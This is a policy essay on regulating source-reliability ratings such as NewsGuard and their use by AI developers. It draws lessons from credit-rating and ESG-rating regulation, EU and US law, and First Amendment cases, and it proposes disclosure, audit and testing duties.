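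But new loans haven't had time to go bad. A pool of subprime mortgages made in 2006 would have started with almost no missed payments, so its top slice would have received the lowest capital requirement, just as it received a triple-A rating. The formula doesn't account for whether the borrowers proved their income or whether they all depend on the same housing market. Removing the agencies eliminated one source of error, but defaults were still hard to predict.

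The move away from ratings has also been slow. The SEC was still removing references to ratings from its rules in 2023, and private contracts and index rules still favoured the three largest agencies. Section 939A seems to have reduced the agencies' legal privileges in the United States without changing their market position much.

### Where ratings still have legal force

Most countries outside the United States still use ratings to decide how much capital banks need. The Basel standard, written by an international committee of bank supervisors, weights each company loan by the borrower's rating. Under the basic 8% requirement, a bank needs $1.60 of capital for a $100 loan to a company rated AA, $6 for one rated BBB, $12 for one rated below BB− and $8 for one with no rating. A bank can therefore need less capital to lend to a weak company if that company avoids getting rated. The EU uses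 these weights too, so a European bank must use a borrower's rating to calculate its capital even though it must not rely mechanically on that rating when it judges the borrower.

Section 939A didn't affect American insurers because the states regulate them. State regulators work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which converts most bonds' ratings directly into capital charges. After the financial crisis, it stopped doing this for mortgage securities and hired outside firms to estimate losses on them. It still converted ratings for most other bonds, including those with private ratings, which the rating agency shows only to the parties involved.

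These private ratings became the subject of a serious dispute in 2025, because life insurers had invested heavily in loans that don't trade publicly. Before later adjustments, a life insurer needs about $2.20 of capital for each $100 of a bond rated BBB−, but about $6 if the rating is three steps lower. The NAIC's analysts had compared about a hundred private ratings with their own assessments and found the private ratings nearly three steps higher on average. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that smaller agencies had a commercial reason to inflate such ratings. The chairman of the Swiss bank UBS compared insurers' behaviour to the rating shopping that preceded the 2008 crisis.

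The gap doesn't prove that the private ratings were wrong. Private loans often give lenders stronger rights than public bonds do. An insurer might also seek a private rating mainly where it expects the NAIC's analysts to be harsh, which would make the sample look worse than the market. Outsiders can't easily check, because the ratings and often the loans are confidential. Since January 2026, the NAIC's analysts have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their own view by three steps or more.

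Congress had removed the legal benefits of ratings, known as the "regulatory license", from federal rules, but they remained valuable in state insurance rules, and companies sought them there. Regulators then had to rebuild some of their own capacity to judge credit. Combining a legal benefit with a confidential rating would be at least as dangerous when the ratings are of news sources.

### Europe's encouragement of source ratings

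The EU's code on disinformation contains the most direct official support for source ratings. Companies that sign up to Commitment 22 agree to help users judge whether sources are trustworthy, including through indicators that independent third parties develop. A platform might show a score beside a link or use the indicators in its recommendations. The code doesn't require platforms to use a particular vendor. Its signatories include vendors as well as platforms, and NewsGuard's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for 2025 lists Commitment 22 under the heading "Empowering Users".

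The code began as a voluntary agreement and became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, on 1 July 2025. Companies still choose whether to join and which commitments to accept, so the EU doesn't require anyone to use source ratings. But the largest platforms and search engines must now pay for an independent audit of the commitments they have accepted. The European Commission can also consider an unexplained refusal to join when deciding whether a platform has broken the law. A platform with a good system of its own may therefore buy a vendor's ratings partly to have something to show the auditor, which would give the vendor a small regulatory license.

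The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, gives news organisations some protection from the largest platforms. An outlet can declare to a platform that it is editorially independent of governments and parties, that it follows recognised editorial standards, and that people review any AI-generated content it publishes. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must normally explain its reasons and give the outlet 24 hours to reply before restricting the outlet's content for breaking the platform's terms of service. Exceptions include measures against serious risks under the Digital Services Act.

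The platform has to decide which declarations to believe, and a recital to the act mentions the Journalism Trust Initiative's machine-readable standard as one kind of information that platforms may rely on. Recitals explain a law but don't impose obligations, so a certificate doesn't guarantee acceptance and an outlet can qualify without one.

This limit is sensible because an outlet gains only a warning and a chance to reply from certification, so it has little reason to pay a lenient auditor. If the EU instead guaranteed certified outlets a prominent place in search results or chatbots' answers, a certificate could be worth a large share of an outlet's income, and audit firms that passed nearly everyone would make a lot of money.

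### American restrictions on source raters

NewsGuard has worked for the EU's Joint Research Centre, the Pentagon and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2024). The Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024.

Congress has put its restrictions in the annual defence authorisation acts, which set policy for the Pentagon and are almost certain to pass. The first restriction began as a broad amendment. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a House committee adopted it in 2023, and it would have blocked Pentagon money for NewsGuard, the Global Disinformation Index, the research company Graphika and any other entity that advises the "blacklisting of news sources based on subjective criteria or political biases".

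The final act was narrower. Its section 1555(a) required agencies with certain Pentagon advertising contracts to certify that they don't place ads according to political preferences "or determinations of misinformation". According to The Washington Times (2023), the section also required defence officials to notify Congress whenever an advertising agency used NewsGuard, the Global Disinformation Index or a similar service.

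President Biden signed the act on 22 December 2023, but *Statement from President Joe Biden on H.R. 2670* (Biden, 2023) interprets the certificate narrowly, as requiring an agency to promise only that it won't place the Pentagon's own ads on those grounds. Under a broader reading, an agency might have had to change how it advertised cars or shampoo to keep a military contract. The Supreme Court has held that the government can't use funding to control speech outside the programme it is paying for.

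The next year's act went further, according to MRC Free Speech America (2024), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, which had campaigned for the restriction. The project said the act barred the Pentagon from contracting with media rating firms such as NewsGuard, Ad Fontes and the Global Disinformation Index. If that is right, the Pentagon could not buy even NewsGuard's data on Russian influence operations.

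President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). *The FY26 NDAA*, a summary by the House Armed Services Committee, says the act bans contracts with "advertising firms like NewsGuard that blacklist conservative news sources". Allen (2025) reported in *NDAA Aims to Block DOW Contracts* that the ban covers contracts for advertising military recruitment. NewsGuard told Allen that it had never had such a contract and didn't plan to seek one.

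So the 2026 provision probably costs NewsGuard little directly. It could matter more to advertising agencies that do want recruitment contracts and have been using NewsGuard's scores for other clients. The committee's summary gives no end date.

The American Legislative Exchange Council drafts model policies for conservative state lawmakers. Its *Statement of Principles on News Censorship* urges governments to avoid services that fact-check or rate outlets, and to choose outlets by "objective, quantitative metrics" such as audience size. Audience size is easier to measure than reliability, but a hoax site can also have a large audience. An army recruiter who bought ads based on audience size alone might place them beside an invented story about the army.

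### Five degrees of reliance

Lawmakers have choices between requiring a rating and banning it:

| What the law does | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a rating | Basel capital rules for company loans | Raters sell access to the rule |
| Protects those who use one | A hypothetical law shielding AI developers that use an approved list | Developers buy protection and ignore quality |
| Accepts one as evidence | The European Media Freedom Act's recital on the Journalism Trust Initiative | Busy officials or platforms treat it as decisive |
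| Stays neutral | Ordinary US law on whether a private reader may buy ratings | Bad ratings can spread without anyone checking them |
| Forbids use | US restrictions on military advertising | Lawmakers decide which raters are biased |

A rule requiring source ratings would be the worst of these options. If chatbots could retrieve news only from sites that scored above 60, any ratings vendor the law recognised would have enormous power over publishers. In the United States, such a rule would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

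Suppose a law protected developers from lawsuits over their choice of sources if they used a government-approved vendor. Developers could decline the protection, but one that expected it to save $5 million in legal costs would pay up to that much for the vendor's list, even if the list was useless. It would also have little reason to add its own checks, which might reveal problems it would then have to fix. Most developers would probably choose the cheapest approved vendor and so share its mistakes.

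Even enforcing a ban requires officials to judge the rater. To decide whether a firm "blacklists conservative news sources", an official has to know which sources are conservative, whether low scores amount to a blacklist, and whether the firm gave those scores because of politics or because the outlets published falsehoods. NewsGuard replied to Allen that it rates Fox News, the *New York Post*, the Washington Free Beacon and many other conservative outlets as credible. Officials would have to decide whether that is a good answer, which requires a view about how reliable those outlets are.

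Congress can avoid some of these questions by naming the companies, but then it has made the judgment itself, and the law stays the same if a named company improves its methods or a new company with worse methods takes its place. Banning all "subjective" ratings doesn't help much, since every source rating contains some judgment.

The campaign against NewsGuard relies on another company's ratings. MRC Free Speech America used AllSides's labels to classify outlets as left-leaning or right-leaning when it measured the gap between NewsGuard's scores for the two groups. It chose AllSides because it wanted an objective source. That was reasonable, but anyone who cites the gap as grounds for a ban is also relying on AllSides's ratings.

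Governments can avoid all of this with private buyers by staying neutral and mostly leaving them alone. The FTC's order on Omnicom gave up that neutrality by restricting what a private company may do with ratings. Governments can't be fully neutral about their own purchases, though, because an army that advertises has to choose some outlets over others. The European Media Freedom Act addresses this by requiring public bodies to award state advertising under transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria that they publish in advance. The Act doesn't name a rater to use or avoid.

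### The case for limited reliance

The best argument for some reliance on ratings is that regulators need information about sources but shouldn't produce it themselves. A European regulator might want to know whether a search engine's AI answers cite more unreliable sites during an election. It can't check thousands of sites in a few weeks. An official list of reliable newspapers would frighten people even if civil servants compiled it honestly, and a future government could use it to punish critics. A private vendor already has the ratings, publishes its criteria and has less power over the press than a ministry.

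Critics can reply that the government still makes the important decision when it picks the vendor. Raters disagree widely about partisan sites, so an official could change a finding by changing vendors. Outsourcing can also leave an outlet with nobody to hold responsible, because the regulator can say the vendor made the judgment and the vendor can say its rating is only an opinion.

The reply is convincing when a rating decides what happens to a particular outlet, but weaker when the regulator only wants to measure a platform. An error about one newspaper hardly changes the share of 10,000 citations that go to poorly rated sites, and the newspaper loses nothing if the regulator never uses its individual score. The regulator can also repeat the calculation with a second vendor's ratings and publish both results. If the share rises from 4% to 9% using one vendor's ratings and from 6% to 12%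 using the other's, the regulator has good reason to ask the company what changed.

When an outlet's rights are at stake, an official should treat a rating as one piece of evidence at most. The outlet should be able to see the rating and respond to it, and the official should have to give reasons that would make sense without the score. For example, the official could cite four false stories that the outlet published and didn't correct, but couldn't cite only a score of 55. Certificates of process are safer than scores for this purpose, because an official can use one without deciding whether an outlet's politics are acceptable.

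Even if officials are only allowed to consult source ratings, their reliance on them can grow, as reliance on credit ratings did after the SEC's 1975 rule for brokers. A legislature could slow this growth by making the permission expire after a few years, so that someone has to show the ratings were useful before officials can keep using them.

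## Rules for vendors and for the AI developers that use them

A government can require a rater to keep records, manage conflicts of interest and publish its methods without relying on its ratings. But people tend to treat such supervision as approval. In 2024, the NAIC's capital rules for American insurers accepted ratings from any agency registered with the SEC without any other test, although the SEC does not check whether the ratings are any good. According to the SEC, the NAIC acknowledged that this could lead to "blind reliance". A register of source raters would carry the same risk, because vendors would cite their registration as evidence that their scores were right.

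### How regulators supervise credit rating agencies

Registration is voluntary for credit rating agencies in the United States. To register, an agency has to satisfy the SEC that it has enough money and staff to produce ratings with integrity and follow its own procedures. The SEC revoked Egan-Jones's registration for government debt and asset-backed securities in 2013. In October 2025, the company applied to get it back, and the SEC questioned whether it had the resources. Egan-Jones replied that more than 10% of its staff work on compliance and governance, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026). The SEC rejected the application in August 2026.

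SEC staff examine every registered agency once a year. They take a sample of ratings and compare what the analysts did with what the agency's written procedures told them to do. They also look at conflicts of interest, complaints and governance. In the round that ended in September 2024, they recorded 25 apparent breaches at eight of the ten agencies, compared with 29 the year before, according to Sidley's *US SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report on NRSROs* (2024). They considered three of the 25 especially serious:

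- At one of the three largest agencies, an analyst voted on a company's rating while owning its securities. The agency reported this itself and later fired the analyst.
- A medium-sized agency left out part of its method when it rated one borrower. Nobody noticed for about five years, although several committees reviewed the rating.
- At a small agency, a senior employee who worked in sales told an analyst that numerous ratings needed action, and a committee met at short notice to take it. The agency denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings.

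Some of the lesser breaches are just as relevant to source raters. One large agency left many ratings out of its public rating histories for several years. Another had no procedure for promptly announcing errors in its methods. Two agencies failed to record why a rating differed from their own model's result. If a rule had required such records before 2008, they might have exposed the adjustments to CDO ratings that Griffin and Tang later had to reconstruct.

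These examinations can catch an agency that breaks its own rules, but they would probably miss one that carefully follows a bad method, such as a model that underestimates how often mortgages default together. They also depend on the agency to fix what the staff find. In 2022 the staff told a small agency to improve how it gathered facts about issuers, and two years later it still hadn't done so adequately.

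In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises credit rating agencies and can fine them directly. On 2 July, ESMA (2026) announced that it had fined Moody's German company €2,145,000 for failing to send it complete, accurate and up-to-date data. ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors to adopt supervisory measures* (2026) describes the steps before the fine. An investigating officer submitted findings in February, ESMA's board discussed them in April, Moody's replied in writing in May, and the board met again in June. Moody's can easily afford the fine and the lawyers, but the legal fees might ruin a vendor with a few dozen staff even if it defended itself successfully.

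ESMA has also fined Scope Ratings, a German agency, €2,197,500 for poor handling of conflicts of interest, according to FX News Group's *ESMA imposes €2.2M fine on Scope Ratings*. British regulators found that some agencies' checks on commercial conflicts were "procedural rather than substantive", according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on credit rating agencies multi-firm review*. A compliance officer can confirm that every analyst has signed a declaration without learning whether anyone in sales has pressured them.

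### The EU's rules for ESG raters

Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 is the closest precedent for supervising companies that rate something contested. It has applied to raters of environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance since 2 July 2026. ESG raters often disagree, as Berg and colleagues found, and the EU didn't try to make them agree. The regulation governs how a rater runs its business and what it discloses, but the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) may not interfere with a rating or the method behind it.

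A company that sells ESG ratings in the EU generally needs ESMA's authorisation. It must publish its methods and main assumptions, and say whether a rating measures the financial risks to a company, the company's effects on the world, or both. If it combines environmental, social and governance scores into one, it must disclose the weights. A rated company gets at least two full working days to point out factual errors before the rater first issues a rating. The rater must also have a complaints procedure. A serious breach of these rules can cost it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

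The duty to say what a score measures would transfer well to source ratings. NewsGuard's total score combines accuracy with transparency, and Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility rating also counts political bias and traffic. If an explanation of what the score measures appeared beside it, developers would be less likely to read 60 out of 100 as a 60% chance that an article is true.

The regulation also bars an ESG rater from selling consulting, audits or credit ratings through the same company, and requires safeguards if it does certain other financial work. A similar rule for source raters might make NewsGuard move its chatbot and its testing of rival chatbots into separate companies. That would keep analysts further from the sales staff, but the same owners would still profit from all three businesses. The extra management could also cost a small vendor more than the separation was worth.

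Small ESG raters can choose a lighter regime for up to three years. They register with ESMA, follow basic rules on organisation and transparency, and pay no supervisory fees. The regulation does not cover ratings that non-profits publish for non-commercial purposes. Size would be a poor basis for regulating source raters, because a very small organisation can be very influential. Several of the datasets that researchers use to check other raters draw on Media Bias/Fact Check's judgments. It would make more sense to base the duties on how a customer uses the ratings, with the strictest duties for scores that automatically determine what a widely used chatbot can read.

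Most early evidence about the regulation concerns its timetable. On 30 July 2026, the EU published the rules on ESMA's fees and the procedure for imposing fines, according to Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA publishes fee and penalty rules for ESG ratings providers* (2026). The Commission had adopted them in April, so raters had some warning, but the final versions came out four weeks after the regulation took effect. Existing raters had until early November to apply for authorisation. It is too soon to know whether small raters will leave the market or users will understand ratings better.

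Of the rules for credit rating agencies, authorisation is the least worth copying, because it would let a government decide who may rate the press. The disclosure rules can work even if vendors aren't licensed.

### Duties for vendors

**Version histories.** A vendor would keep every past score, with the date and reason for each change, and mark which changes corrected a mistake. This would cost little, since even NewsGuard's roughly 115,000 verdicts on websites (12,765 sites with nine criteria each) would fit in a small file, and researchers have already compared dated copies of its database. The main objection is that a free public history would give away much of what a vendor sells. US rules for credit ratings address this by letting agencies delay publication for 12 months if the issuer paid and 24 months otherwise. A source rater could also delay the public history while sending customers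 each change immediately. The missing histories at the large credit rating agency suggest that someone should occasionally compare the published file with the vendor's own records.

**Customers and funders.** Outsiders can't judge a vendor's conflicts of interest without knowing who pays it. But hostile officials could use a public customer list to choose whom to pressure, as NewsGuard feared when the FTC asked for a list. A vendor could instead publish the shares of its revenue that come from advertisers, AI developers, governments and rated outlets, and name only the customers that supply at least 10% of its revenue. An accountant could prepare this in a few days. The rule would have to count companies with the same owner as one customer, so that a large customer couldn't avoid being named by splitting its contract among them.

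The 10% threshold would be awkward for a new vendor with only five customers, which might have to name them all. It could get an exemption for a few years, as some new credit rating agencies did from the SEC's limit on large clients. Donors need more protection than customers. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential.

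**Notice and appeal.** Sending an outlet its draft verdict takes almost no work, but answering objections can take a lot. If 5% of the outlets on a list of 11,000 object and each objection takes four hours, the vendor needs 2,200 hours, more than one person's working year. NewsGuard could handle that, but Media Bias/Fact Check, which relies partly on volunteers, would struggle. Small raters could share a panel of outside reviewers, or spread the work over several years by sending notices only when they review a site.

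A vendor could technically meet this duty with a vague notice, so the notice would have to identify the articles behind each failed criterion. Complaint systems can also fail in practice. The SEC found that one credit rating agency's process for anonymous complaints was hard to locate and that another agency hadn't logged two complaints. If vendors published how many appeals they received and how many they upheld, outlets could at least judge whether appealing was worth the effort.

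**Outside accuracy audits.** None of the other duties would show whether the scores are right. An audit could work like this:

1. The vendor deposits a dated copy of its scores, so that it can't change them later.
2. The auditor randomly picks 400 sites from each of three score bands and one recent article from each site.
3. Fact-checkers with mixed politics judge the articles without seeing the outlets' names.
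4. The auditor publishes the share of articles in each band that contain a serious falsehood.

If the share is 10%, a sample of 400 has a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is enough to distinguish the band from one where the share is 20%, but one article is almost no evidence about an individual outlet. At three hours an article, 1,200 articles would take 3,600 hours, or about two people's work for a year.

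This would be too expensive for a small rater on its own. But several vendors could split the cost of one sample of sites they had all rated, because whether an article is false doesn't depend on who rated the outlet. A vendor might still improve its results by refusing to rate difficult sites, so the auditor should also report how many sites each vendor leaves out. Vendors shouldn't choose their own auditors, for the same reason that factories in Gujarat shouldn't have chosen theirs.

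### What developers already have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets and, for text the developer collected from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper that isn't on the list can't tell whether a rating excluded it. It may be too small to appear or may have blocked the developer's software from collecting its pages.

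The template has an entry for how the developer removed illegal content but no required entry for filters based on reliability. Developers do have to describe filtering in separate technical documentation, which EU regulators can request. So the Commission could find out that a developer had used source ratings, but the affected outlets and users would have no right to know.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) points to disclosure laws in several American states. One of them, California's AB 2013, makes developers say whether they cleaned or modified their training data and why. This sounds closer to what outlets need, but a developer could probably comply by saying only that it had "filtered for quality".

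The US Office of Management and Budget's memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers language models that federal agencies buy. Sellers must supply an acceptable-use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more detail about how the seller trained the model, but the memo doesn't specifically require sellers to name source ratings. FDD complains that agencies still can't inspect training data or retrieval systems, or tell whether an answer relied heavily on a hostile state's media.

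A procurement rule proposed in June 2026 would go beyond disclosure. It would require a model to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" (Szóka, Jung and Boulton 2026, *Comments of TechFreedom*) and bar contractors from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into its answers. An official who regards NewsGuard as partisan could read this as a ban on using its scores, while another could see the same scores as a way to meet the rule's requirement for truthful answers.

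FDD has proposed that the FTC take a more modest approach. It says a developer that advertises accuracy should keep records of its main data sources and of how it chooses what influences the model's answers. FDD wants the FTC to issue guidance that treats such records as evidence of good faith, without adding a reporting requirement. It also compares answers based on state media to undisclosed paid endorsements. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a paid endorser knows who the sponsor is, while a developer often can't tell which training text influenced an answer.

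### Duties for developers

The most useful addition would be to require developers to state plainly which ratings they use, at which stage, and with what cut-off. A developer might write, "We remove from search results any site that vendor X scores below 40. We do not use its scores in training." The rule should cover any score for a whole outlet, including the developer's own. If it covered only vendors' ratings, a developer could evade it by training its own software to imitate them and then truthfully saying that it licenses none.

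Developers would spend even less on logging which version of the scores went into each model and each change to the search system. A developer that doesn't keep this log can't act properly on a vendor's corrections. Trade secrets are no obstacle, because the log can stay private until a dispute arises.

The harder duty is to test how much the ratings affect a model's answers. For retrieval, a developer could ask its chatbot the same 1,000 news questions four times: twice with the usual ratings, once with none, and once with another vendor's. The repeated run shows how much the answers vary when the ratings stay the same. If 8% of answers differ in substance between the two identical runs and 14% differ when the developer removes the ratings, the ratings probably account for about six percentage points of the change.

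Graders would have to compare 3,000 pairs of answers. At two minutes a pair, that takes 100 hours, which even a small developer could manage. The graders would also need to check which answers were more accurate, because a filter that changes many answers could be making them better or worse. A developer could make the filter's effect look small by asking only easy questions, so an outside group should write some of the questions and keep them secret. The questions should include local news and other subjects with few sources, where losing one outlet matters most.

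Pretraining is much harder to test, because no developer would train a second frontier model to see what a filter did. A developer could instead train two small models on the same text, one with the filter and one without. The result might not hold for a much larger model, but it would be better evidence than a vendor's assurance. Fine-tuning is between the two in difficulty, since a developer can repeat that stage from the same starting model for far less money.

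Outlets also need a way to ask for a correction. The kind of feedback button M-26-04 requires is designed for chatbot users, and a newspaper may never see the answers that left it out. A public look-up page would help more. A publisher could enter its web address, see whether the developer currently excludes or demotes the site and which rating led to that, and follow a link to the vendor's complaints process. Spammers could use the page to learn how to get past the filter, so the developer might limit it to people who can prove they run the site.

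### Limits under US free-speech law

European legislators could probably impose most of these duties. American legislators have less freedom to do so, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to change or compel private speech.

*Moody v. NetChoice* concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large social networks could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority explained that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression. The government also may not rebalance private speech, so a law requiring developers to use "balanced" source ratings would almost certainly fail if a chatbot's answers count as the developer's speech.

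Szóka and colleagues argue that the First Amendment protects AI developers' editorial choices. The Supreme Court hasn't decided the question, and Justice Barrett suggested in *Moody* that the protection may be weaker when people leave the judgment to an AI system. A cut-off of 60 on a vendor's scale should be easier to defend than most of what a model does, because people chose the vendor and the number.

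The Florida law also made platforms explain each removal to the user. A federal appeals court blocked that part in 2022, noting that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in three months. The Supreme Court later threw out the appeals court's whole decision, but said that courts should ask whether such a duty unduly burdens expression. A law that made developers notify every site they had filtered out of pretraining data, possibly millions of them, would invite the same objection, but the look-up page would be much less of a burden.

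*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limits the statements that governments can require. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or cheap state services, including abortion. Governments have more freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own services, but the Supreme Court held that this notice didn't qualify. California also required unlicensed centres to say that they had no licence. Although this statement was factual, the Court objected to the burden, because a centre's two-word billboard would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

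A later case is closer to source ratings. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court said this forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. Together, these cases suggest how courts might treat different disclosures:

| What a law makes the developer disclose | Likely treatment |
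|---|---|
| The vendor, the stage and the cut-off | Easiest to defend, because it is short and factual |
| Its definition of an unreliable source | Open to the objection in *X Corp.* |
| That an answer relies on a hostile state's media | Defensible for RT, but disputed for Al Jazeera |
| That its system isn't designed to give the best answer | Probably unconstitutional, because this is a contested opinion |

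The last row is based on the disclosure that the FTC's proposed policy on AI accuracy invites. Szóka and colleagues object that a developer makes editorial choices because it thinks they lead to better answers, so the government would be forcing it to criticize its own product. Their argument is much less convincing against the first row, which only requires the developer to say what it did.

Vendors have similar protection. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. Courts would probably also strike down a law that made NewsGuard attach an outlet's reply to its label. NewsGuard already publishes replies voluntarily. So some of the most useful protections for American outlets will have to come from voluntary codes or contracts.

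### Voluntary codes and contracts

In 2004, the International Organization of Securities Commissions, an association of regulators, published a voluntary code for credit rating agencies on managing conflicts of interest and protecting the quality of ratings. The EU relied on this code until the crisis and then passed a law. AI companies' voluntary promises also have a mixed reputation. Nobody could enforce the safety pledges that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made in 2023, and EPIC says that all seven companies failed to live up to them. EPIC was arguing for state laws, so it had a reason to judge the companies harshly.

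A contract between a vendor and a developer is easier to enforce and can be more specific. The developer could require a version number for every score, notice of corrections within a day, access to the evidence behind each verdict, and a share in an accuracy audit. The vendor could require the developer to install updates within a week, name the vendor publicly, and not treat scores as probabilities. A large developer has enough bargaining power to get most of its terms from a small vendor without a new law.

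The rated outlet isn't a party to the contract between the vendor and the AI developer, and both companies may prefer to keep the contract secret. An industry group could publish standard terms that let an outlet enforce a few promises directly, such as a reply to its complaint within 30 days. Customers could then ask vendors and developers whether they had adopted the terms.

Public promises can also become enforceable. Szóka and colleagues describe the FTC's case against Agora Financial, which sold a book about diabetes. In 2020, a federal court found only two of its advertising claims misleading enough to act on. One was that the book's method had nothing to do with changing your diet, although part of it was entirely about diet. The other was that scientists had proved the method could reverse diabetes in 28 days. By that standard, the FTC could enforce a developer's promise that "we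 correct excluded outlets' scores within seven days," because it could check the developer's logs.
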